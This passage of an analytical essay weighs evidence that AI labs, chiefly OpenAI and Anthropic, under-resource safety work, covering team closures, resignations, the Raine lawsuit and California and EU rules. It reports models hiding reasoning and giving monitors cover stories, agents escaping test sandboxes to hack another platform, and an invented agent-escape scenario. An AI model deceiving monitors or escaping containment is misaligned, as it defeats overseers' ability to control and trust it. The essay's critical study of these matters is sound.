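One of them, Rosie Campbell, had worked on a team studying the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person. The Piedmont Exedra reports her testimony that OpenAI dissolved both her team and Superalignment. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Her account is better evidence than a changed name on an organisation chart because she described what happened to the work as well as to the team. It is still one person's view of the available jobs, and others may have continued similar research elsewhere in the company.

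According to the newspaper, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close, but Kahn reported its closure in May 2024. Kahn's date is almost certainly right, since he was writing within days of the event. The discrepancy does not affect the main point, that both teams closed.

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether AI development required huge amounts of computing. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that computing was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." But the Superalignment plan needed a great deal of computing. If safety research depends on expensive chips, the products that pay for those chips may help safety research as well as compete with it. This is a fair point in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't establish what share of the chips the safety researchers got.

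Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He was praising his own team, and the importance of its work doesn't show what resources it had.

A lawyer for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, pointed out that the stake held by OpenAI's nonprofit parent was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, whether there was any part of the mission that OpenAI could not afford. Schizer replied that a more faithful board would have secured even more. Neither man addressed how much reached the safety teams. A rich organisation can easily leave a small team short of resources, as Meta's refusal of 45 staff posts suggests.

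The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's case because it found that he had sued too late, *Could anything but profit steer AI* reports. OpenAI's lawyers had rejected Musk's allegations, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but a win on timing does not refute what the witnesses said about the safety teams. A win for Musk would not have confirmed it either. The judge had warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

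### Counting the people who left

The best-known headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 of them remained.

This estimate came from someone who had already left the company, and it covered people who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, but not everyone who tried to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers. A company could lose half of its long-term risk staff while its total safety staff grew.

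Kokotajlo was also counting departures, which are not necessarily cuts. If 14 people leave and the company hires 14 others, the team loses a lot of experience but its headcount stays the same. Many of the people who left OpenAI chose to go. Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which is a reason for quitting but isn't evidence of whether his team had enough people.

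Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who left in the months before May 2024. Adding those to Kokotajlo's 14 would probably count some people twice. Personnel records showing who joined, left and changed jobs would give an accurate total. Without those records, it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI lost a large share of its long-term safety researchers in 2024, but not that it halved the number of such positions.

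### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, explained his own resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies.

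The table separates what the insiders reportedly said about resources from what they said about other things, because readers could easily take all three cases as evidence that the labs give their safety teams too few resources.

| Insiders | Priorities and culture | Danger | Safety resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The labs care more about beating rivals than about safety | AI systems will soon be "superhuman" and able to hack anything | No claim reported |
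| Robinson | OpenAI's "culture is broken" | Failures are growing as systems become more capable | Launches come too fast to leave enough room for care |
| Axios's sources | Executives may choose profits over safety | The strongest unreleased models may be impossible to contain | No figures reported |

Coxon's complaint that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is both a judgement about their priorities and a forecast. Neither company replied immediately, but Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

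Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had good reason to be tactful, so his reply shows that Coxon's worry was not just one unhappy employee's opinion. It can't confirm the forecast, and it makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic has enough safety staff. A company that knows how to solve a problem can estimate how many people it needs. If nobody has a plan, 500 researchers might be too few, or 50 with the right idea might be plenty.

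Robinson came closer to a claim about resources. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Twelve launches in his three and a half years at the company would average one every three and a half months. Staff time is a safety resource, so his view resembles the complaints about schedule pressure at Boeing. OpenAI could test his view by comparing how long staff had to check each model, how many people checked it, and which planned tests they dropped or shortened.

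But Robinson's main criticism was of the company's method, not its staffing. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he calls the culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing the problems it finds, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". If he is right, hiring more people to write safety reports would not solve the problem. The company would have to find more problems before release, which would require a different approach to launching and might also require more staff.

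OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Both this and everything Robinson said could be true, because practices can improve and still fall further behind what the systems can do.

Robinson left soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals reduced the safety staff by three, at least temporarily, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI decided to spend less on safety. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report on Robinson's resignation did not connect it to the dismissals.

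The people who spoke to Axios said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that some of those models hid their reasoning or gave a "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The claims about hidden reasoning are factual claims that test records could confirm. The claim that "many employees" are afraid is much vaguer. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but some worked outside the two companies, and reporters don't choose sources at random. An anonymous survey of all staff, like Boeing's in 2024, would give a better idea of how common the fear is.

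The companies did not dismiss these worries. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. A delay sets a company back in a race, so this is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put speed first, though it would be stronger if we knew how long the delay was.

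Mills also quotes a post that Hubinger wrote in September: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." Hubinger is judging whether safety work is adequate for the pace of development, without giving a number. A lab that doubled its safety team while its models improved four times as fast could fall behind even though every staffing figure it published was rising. It could also catch up by slowing development, without hiring anyone.

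### When AI does the safety research

Headcount is an imperfect measure of safety work, and it gets worse when AI agents do some of the research. For example, a lab might use agents to test ways of making a model less deceptive and keep whichever works best. These agents would be an early version of the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted its Superalignment team to build.

With such agents, a lab could halve its safety staff and still do more safety research if it gave the remaining people enough computing power. It could also severely limit the team's work without cutting any staff, by taking away its computing power. In both cases, an insider who reported only the headcount would give the wrong impression, even if the number was right.

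People would still matter, because agents like these need a way to measure whether a method has worked. Someone has to notice problems that nobody has measured yet and decide whether an apparent success is real. Suppose a team of 20 researchers runs 100 agents, and each researcher can properly check the work of five. If the lab cuts the team to ten researchers and keeps all the agents, the amount of research stays the same, but the team can properly check only half of it. Counting papers would not reveal the loss, and counting researchers would reveal it only to someone who also knew the number of agents.

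A lab can use its AI agents to make its models more capable or safer, so it also matters how the lab divides them between the two kinds of work. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the labs do, outsiders will find it even harder to see how much of the best models' work goes into safety.

### What the labs could publish

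The 20% pledge is still unusual because it put a number on safety resources. In their reported replies to the critics of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described requirements, delays and good intentions, but gave no figures for safety staff, spending or computing. Anthropic has since gone public, but this may not reveal much more about its safety spending, because American accounting rules require listed companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it is for safety.

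A bare percentage would not be enough either, because so much depends on what the lab counts. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its techniques for aligning AI. The same training makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. If a lab spent 2% of its computing on research into controlling future systems and 18% on this kind of training, it could say that it spent 20% on alignment, and a critic could say that it spent 2%. (These figures are invented too.)

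The most useful disclosure would include how much computing power the lab used each quarter, both for safety research and in total, and what it counted as safety. It would also include how many people checked the results and how often the lab refused computing requests from safety teams compared with other teams. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter in 2024, so it should have most of these numbers.

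## Has thin safety work at an AI lab been shown to cause harm?

As of early December 2026, no court or official inquiry appears to have found that thin safety work at an AI lab caused a particular harm. The most detailed claim of this kind concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. There is good evidence that OpenAI hurried its safety testing and that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail in long conversations, but much less evidence that the hurried testing caused the failure.

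### What the Raines allege

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They said Altman had moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleged the following chain of events in a longer *First Amended Complaint* that October.

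1. Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before.
2. OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted longer.
3. The rush left ChatGPT with contradictory rules about self-harm, and the tests missed how its safeguards weaken in long conversations.
4. ChatGPT kept talking to Adam about suicide, gave him dangerous information and drew him away from his family.
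5. Adam died as a result.

The launch date is public, but proving why Altman chose it would require internal messages. The testing was probably hurried, though the claim that it took a single week rests on press reports. The lawyers quote an unnamed employee, who said "We basically failed at the process", and OpenAI's preparedness team, which conceded that the testing was "squeezed". When *The Washington Post* reported this in July 2024, OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff.

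The claim that Altman personally overruled the safety staff is weaker because the lawyers cite no witness or document for it. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim, but repeating it in a second lawsuit doesn't corroborate it.

The testing that OpenAI shortened was also poorly matched to the harm. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, so another two months of its tests might have revealed nothing about how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. The lawyers also cite Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, but his team's work on future systems had even less to do with what happened to Adam.

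### A longer test or a better one?

The best evidence in the case comes from OpenAI's own publications. In August 2025 the company released safety scores for GPT-5, a newer model, and some for GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. OpenAI wrote the same month that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

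Conversation length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. A tester who asks one question will almost certainly miss the problem, but someone who asks 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if the answers are independent. The lawyers say Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day during his last weeks.

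But this is a criticism of the test OpenAI chose, and it is not clear that more time would have changed the choice. Two more months of testing with single questions would probably have produced another perfect score. To connect the rush to the failure, the family would need evidence of something like a plan for longer test conversations that OpenAI dropped to meet the launch date. OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to run such tests. If it didn't run them because it had too few people, that would be a better argument about staffing than the one based on the hurried week, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

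### Haste or choice?

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Five days before it launched GPT-4o, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should let troubled users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but should not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. The Model Spec still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

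These changes can be confirmed without a whistleblower, but the family's lawyers overstate the first one. They say the 2022 rule barred any discussion of suicide. As worded, it covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who says he feels hopeless is not asking for that. There is also a reasonable case for not cutting off someone in distress. But telling a chatbot to stay in the conversation was dangerous because its safeguards could weaken the longer it went on. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told TIME.

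The lawyers say both that OpenAI wrote the rules too quickly to notice the contradiction and that it removed the old refusals on purpose to keep users engaged. Both explanations could be partly true, but haste in May 2024 can't explain a revision made nine months later. If the changes were deliberate, more safety staff might only have meant more people objecting. Meta's staff objected to cosmetic surgery filters and were overruled. The second explanation is more damaging to OpenAI, but it gives less support to the claim that thin safety work caused the death.

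### Did ChatGPT cause the death?

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that Adam's full chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company's lawyers also said that he had disguised his intentions to get around ChatGPT's warnings, The Decoder reports.

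Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are important evidence, but they don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to the harm. A dangerous answer is most likely to hurt a person who is already at risk, and California's substantial-factor test doesn't require a cause to be the only one. OpenAI also argued that the harm was at least partly due to Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and to other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. "At least partly" doesn't rule out ChatGPT as another cause.

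Users are also known to get around chatbots' warnings, and one purpose of safety testing is to find such workarounds before release. If Adam got around them by disguising his intentions, that supports the family's argument that OpenAI tested too little.

The company counts more than 100 directions to seek help, while the family's lawyers say that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content and that the company never stopped a conversation. Both counts can be right. The public has seen only part of the chats, and OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the family quoted them selectively. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only a portion of them sealed, so a jury may be able to judge this much better than outsiders can now.

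The flags suggest a more direct way in which extra staff might have helped, since a person could have read the flagged messages and stepped in. The lawyers don't say that OpenAI had too few reviewers for this. They say it had the means to intervene and chose not to use them. It would have been a large job. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a motion that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). If one user in 1,000 set off a serious flag each week, and each case took five minutes to read, OpenAI would have needed about 1,500 full-time reviewers. (The rate and the five minutes are invented.)

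### The other lawsuits

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, also alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o and limited its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a judge took charge of the proceeding. OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48 among the first eight cases.

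The rulings so far concern whether and where cases can proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that a related case was already under way in state court, so the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. In 2025 a Florida court let product design claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, go forward, but Mondaq reports that the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

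OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees, it may never consider how well OpenAI had tested the chatbot.

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI that share much of their text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research, insiders' warnings, and insufficient testing before releases. The suits bring the best-known claim that an AI lab under-resourced safety work into court, but mainly as evidence that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The states could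 prove that without showing that the missing computing power hurt anyone. They could also force OpenAI to hand over its computing budgets, which would be useful whoever wins.

### Harms that have not happened

Insiders who say that neglect at a lab could end in catastrophe are making a forecast. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no wreckage to examine and no victim's history for a jury to review. The available evidence is about risk: how models behave in tests, what has gone wrong on a smaller scale, and what informed people expect.

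Several advocacy groups have asked a court to act on such a forecast. On 12 November, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They first describe an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's supposedly protected environments, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. The groups say that OpenAI did not discover this for days, and that AI companies were later investigating thousands of similar events, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

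These incidents are real harms, though small compared with what the groups fear. Like the shuttle's damaged O-rings, they are something investigators can count before a disaster. The days of delay are the most relevant detail, because a lab can staff the monitoring of agents well or badly. But even a well-staffed team can miss something its monitoring tools don't record. Blaming a staff shortage would require knowing who or what was watching those agents, and whether anyone had asked for more.

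Expert opinion is harder to check. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models low-risk. The two views are consistent if nearly all the danger he sees comes from models that don't exist yet. In that case, his estimate is a poor guide to whether today's safety teams are big enough for today's models.

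Ten safe years would not prove Hubinger wrong either, because his 10% risk estimate leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would give a safe decade a 99.9% chance. That is only about 1.1 times as high, so a safe decade would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar past events, which insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, which astronomers have for asteroids. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so they regard the estimates as guesses expressed as numbers.

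This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is small, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a more positive case for calm, arguing that organisations adopt new technology slowly and so have time to notice failures and respond. The July incident is a problem for that argument because it began inside a lab, where slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. However, OpenAI found out within days, and the agents had not caused a catastrophe.

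### Does "few resources" mean "high risk"?

A person could accept Hubinger's estimate and still doubt that a shortage of safety work contributes much to the risk. To use invented figures, suppose the risk is 10% with labs' current safety teams. If doubling their work would cut the risk to 6%, the shortage accounts for four percentage points, but if doubling it would not lower the risk, the shortage accounts for none. Inferring high risk from few resources therefore assumes that more resources would have lowered the risk.

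There is decent evidence that more safety work reduces harm when a lab already knows roughly what to look for. Testers found GPT-4o's weakness once they tried longer conversations. Detecting escaped agents faster would give them less time to do damage. Random workplace inspections have modestly reduced injuries, so extra checking can work even when nobody knows where the next accident will be. A very small team probably leaves some easy, useful work undone, so the first few additional people may help the most.

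The premise is less secure for the catastrophes that worry insiders most. A lab can't test whether its methods control a system much smarter than its staff until it has something close to such a system. If the methods don't work, doubling the number of people applying them won't help, and it could do harm if encouraging results persuaded managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Hubinger has agreed that Anthropic has no plan yet. That seems to be a reason to pay more people to look for one, but nobody can say how much the search would lower the risk, because nobody knows whether it would succeed.

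The pace of development may also matter more than the size of the team. Suppose each new model needs 12 months of safety work from the present staff, and half of that work has to be done in sequence because each experiment depends on the one before. Doubling the staff would shorten only the other half, from six months to three, for a total of nine months. Even an unlimited staff could not finish in less than six. A lab that released a new model every four months would always be behind. These numbers are made up, but the problem is familiar, and the Raines' complaint is mostly about lost time. If OpenAI did cut months of testing to a week, more testers would not necessarily have made up the difference.

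A single lab also controls only part of the risk. If the five companies in the November lawsuit were equally dangerous, and one made its models perfectly safe, four fifths of the danger would remain. Some defences belong outside the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the people who run email systems may be better placed to stop the fraud. Their point applies much less to agents that escape from a lab's computers, because the lab is the first and possibly the only defence against them.

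More safety work would probably lower the risk somewhat. Testing and monitoring would probably do so more reliably than research into systems that don't exist yet. But this is far from showing that a thinly staffed lab is heading for disaster. Labs could measure part of the effect fairly cheaply by having one group of testers examine a model for a week and another group of the same size examine it for two months, without sharing findings. The serious faults that only the second group found would show how much the extra time helped.

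## How much weight should each kind of claim get when it concerns an AI lab?

An insider's claim about the size of their own team at an AI lab deserves a lot of weight, even without documents. A claim that the team was too small and that this caused a harm deserves much less, until someone can show what the missing people would have done. Take this invented statement by an engineer who has left a lab:

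"In March they cut the team that reads alerts about our AI agents from 12 people to 6. In May an agent broke out of a test and deleted another company's files, because there was nobody left to catch it."

The engineer left in April and now works for a rival lab. Her old lab replies that it has "more people working on safety than ever" and that its monitoring systems were running throughout the incident.

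### Taking the claim apart

The statement contains three kinds of claim. The cut from 12 people to six is a staffing fact. "Nobody left to catch it" is an adequacy judgement, and it is exaggerated because six people remained. "Because" introduces a causal claim. She doesn't mention an overruled objection, so a useful follow-up question is whether anyone on the team opposed the cut in writing.

The weight of each claim also depends on what the whistleblower could have seen. She was on the team in March and knows who lost their jobs. Her account of the escape is second-hand because she had left by May.

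Her staffing figure also needs to be read alongside the workload and the date of the cut. The most useful measure of workload is the number of alerts each person had to read. With half the staff gone, each remaining person would have had four times as many alerts if the total doubled in March, but only half as many if new software began filtering out three quarters of them. The date matters because the lab may have announced the cut in March and made it in June, after the escape. People made this mistake with Boeing, reporting a plan to cut 900 inspectors as a cut that had already happened.

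The lab's denial leaves many of the claims against it unanswered. The lab could have more safety staff than ever and still have halved this team. Its monitoring systems could have been running all night with nobody reading the alerts.

Real denials need the same reading. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesman, who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every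 major lab had identified and listed what the company had done since the attack.

The company does not dispute either number in the quoted reply, but this is only weak evidence that the numbers are right, because a company facing a lawsuit has good reasons not to argue about details in the press. Both totals could be accurate without anyone having hidden anything, if they cover different periods or define a loss of control differently.

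A second source helps most when it doesn't depend on the first. The company that lost its files would be a better source on the attack than another engineer who lost a job in March, but it would have no information about the lab's payroll.

The last step is to judge each causal link separately. Did the escape set off an alert? How quickly did the old team of 12 read such alerts? And did the agent delete the files, or had someone else also broken into the company's systems?

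### Putting numbers on the chain

The probabilities below are illustrative. Each one assumes that the answers to all the earlier questions are yes.

| Question | Chance of yes | Chance that every answer so far is yes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did the lab cut the team from 12 to six? | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Were six people too few? | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Would the missing work have caught the escape in time? | 0.4 | 0.25 |
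| Did the escape cause the loss of the files? | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The engineer is very probably right about the cut and more likely than not right that it left the team too small, but her whole story has only about a 15% chance of being true. The other 85% includes cases in which the shortage did damage in another way, such as by slowing the clean-up, so it doesn't all favour the lab.

The 15% is also rough. If each of the four estimates were 0.1 higher, the result would be 28%, and if each were 0.1 lower, it would be 7%. The calculation is still useful for showing which estimate matters most. Certainty about the cut would raise the result only to 17%, while raising the third figure from 0.4 to 0.8 would double it to 30%. A journalist with a week left to work on this story should therefore look for the alert log before a second organisation chart.

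### What an email can and cannot change

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim given new evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a reporter obtains an email from March telling six members of the team that their jobs have ended. Such an email might turn up 60% of the time if the lab had made the cut, and 3% of the time if it had not (someone might have forged the email, or the lab might have reversed the decision). The likelihood ratio is then 60/3, or 20. Multiplying the earlier odds of 9 to 1 by 20 gives 180 to 1, so the probability that the cut happened rises from 90% to over 99%.

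The same email barely affects the answer to the third question, because the lab would have sent it whether or not a full team would have caught the agent. Perhaps it mentions that the six worked nights, and the escape happened at night. If that makes the email 1.1 times as likely in the case where they would have caught the agent, the third probability rises from 40% to 42%. Overall, the email raises the probability of the whole story from 15% to 18%.

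So a newspaper could prove the engineer right about the cut by printing the email, but this would add almost no support for the causal claim. Readers may miss this because the email makes the whole story seem more credible.

The log could change these estimates much more. Suppose it shows that the escape set off an alert at 2 a.m. that nobody opened until 9 a.m., and that the old team had usually opened such alerts within ten minutes. If this evidence is ten times as likely when a full team would have caught the agent as when it would not have, the third figure rises to 87% and the probability of the whole story to about 33%, without counting what the log implies about whether six people were enough. But the log could also show that someone opened the alert within two minutes and dismissed it as harmless. That would seriously weaken the causal claim, because the lab had enough people to read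 the alert.

### Money, contracts and grievances

Insiders at AI labs have unusual reasons to stay silent. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage. Someone who takes such a risk is less likely to have invented a staffing fact, but the risk is much weaker support for a forecast, since people can be sincerely wrong about the future.

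Because of these contracts, public silence from 20 colleagues is poor evidence that they disagree with the one who spoke. An insider who gives no figures may be obeying a confidentiality agreement, so vagueness should count against them less than against someone free to publish documents. Outsiders still can't check a vague claim, so they shouldn't fill in the missing number.

Current employees who own shares have another reason to stay silent, because they lose money if bad news lowers the company's value. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes legal worries and collective rewards of this kind as causes of self-censorship. A current employee who reports a staffing shortage is speaking against their own interest, so their claim deserves more weight than a colleague's claim that everything is fine.

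The invented engineer has the opposite interest because she works for a rival. Lying about the headcount would be risky because her old lab could quickly disprove it, so the first figure might fall only from 0.9 to 0.85. Bias could more easily affect her judgement that six people were too few. If that figure falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the probability of the whole story drops to about 10%. But her new job may also have taught her how another lab staffs the same work, which would make her a better judge of adequate staffing. It would help to ask her how many people do this job at the rival.

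Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Readers who can't tell who is right about the firing can still judge her objections, which she made before the firing gave her a grievance.

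### Few labs and no accident board

No study of many similar labs can supply the third figure, as hospital studies can for nurses, because there are only a handful of leading labs and each keeps changing its models, tools and team sizes. Research on nurses and workplace inspections suggests a modest effect, but those kinds of work are very different from an AI lab's. A reader should therefore distrust both an insider who is sure the cut caused the escape and a lab that is sure the cut did no harm.

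No independent body has powers like the NTSB's to investigate AI accidents. The nearest substitute in California is the attorney general, who opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, his power to demand records hasn't yet produced many. Bonta is also a party to the case. He needs to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and he could win without finding out how many people were watching the agents.

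The lack of an official finding that thin staffing caused an AI accident is thus weak evidence that it didn't. Much of the detail now comes from the labs' own reports. These are most believable where they admit something embarrassing, as when OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They are less reliable as a complete list of causes, since a lab has little reason to disclose that it ignored a request for more staff.

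### What California's law makes checkable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

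The law doesn't require a lab to disclose how many safety staff it has, what it spends on them or how much computing power they get. Readers therefore couldn't use public documents to check the engineer's claim that her team went from 12 people to six, unless the lab had put something relevant in its framework. If the lab had promised there that a person would read every urgent alert within an hour, her account would be evidence that it had broken the law.

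A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deleted files alone would count only if the damage exceeded $1 billion, or if the agent had deceived the lab's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke such deception. The lab might therefore have no duty to report the invented escape.

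SB 53 helps more with claims about overruled objections. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel where staff who work on the risk of such incidents can report serious dangers. Developers must send whoever files a report monthly updates, and in most cases must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could produce dated evidence like Boisjoly's memo, along with a record of who received the warning and how they responded.

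The public probably won't see that evidence. The law protects these employees when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they go to newspapers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. Outsiders therefore often won't be able to read the claims of the insiders with the best legal protection.

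Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so excluding contractors leaves some well-informed witnesses without these protections. It also calls the $10,000 fine for retaliation "meagre", although employees can sue for damages. If an employee who sues shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

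California doesn't require anyone to audit the labs. One newer law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory. That same month, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to send confidential reports to her office (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

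### What Europe's rules add

The European Union comes closer to regulating safety resources directly. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their boards will oversee whether the people managing serious risks have "appropriate" resources, including staff, money and computing power. The code sets no numbers, but signatories must keep track of key decisions and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask how the lab decided that six people were enough, which would test adequacy better than anything in SB 53.

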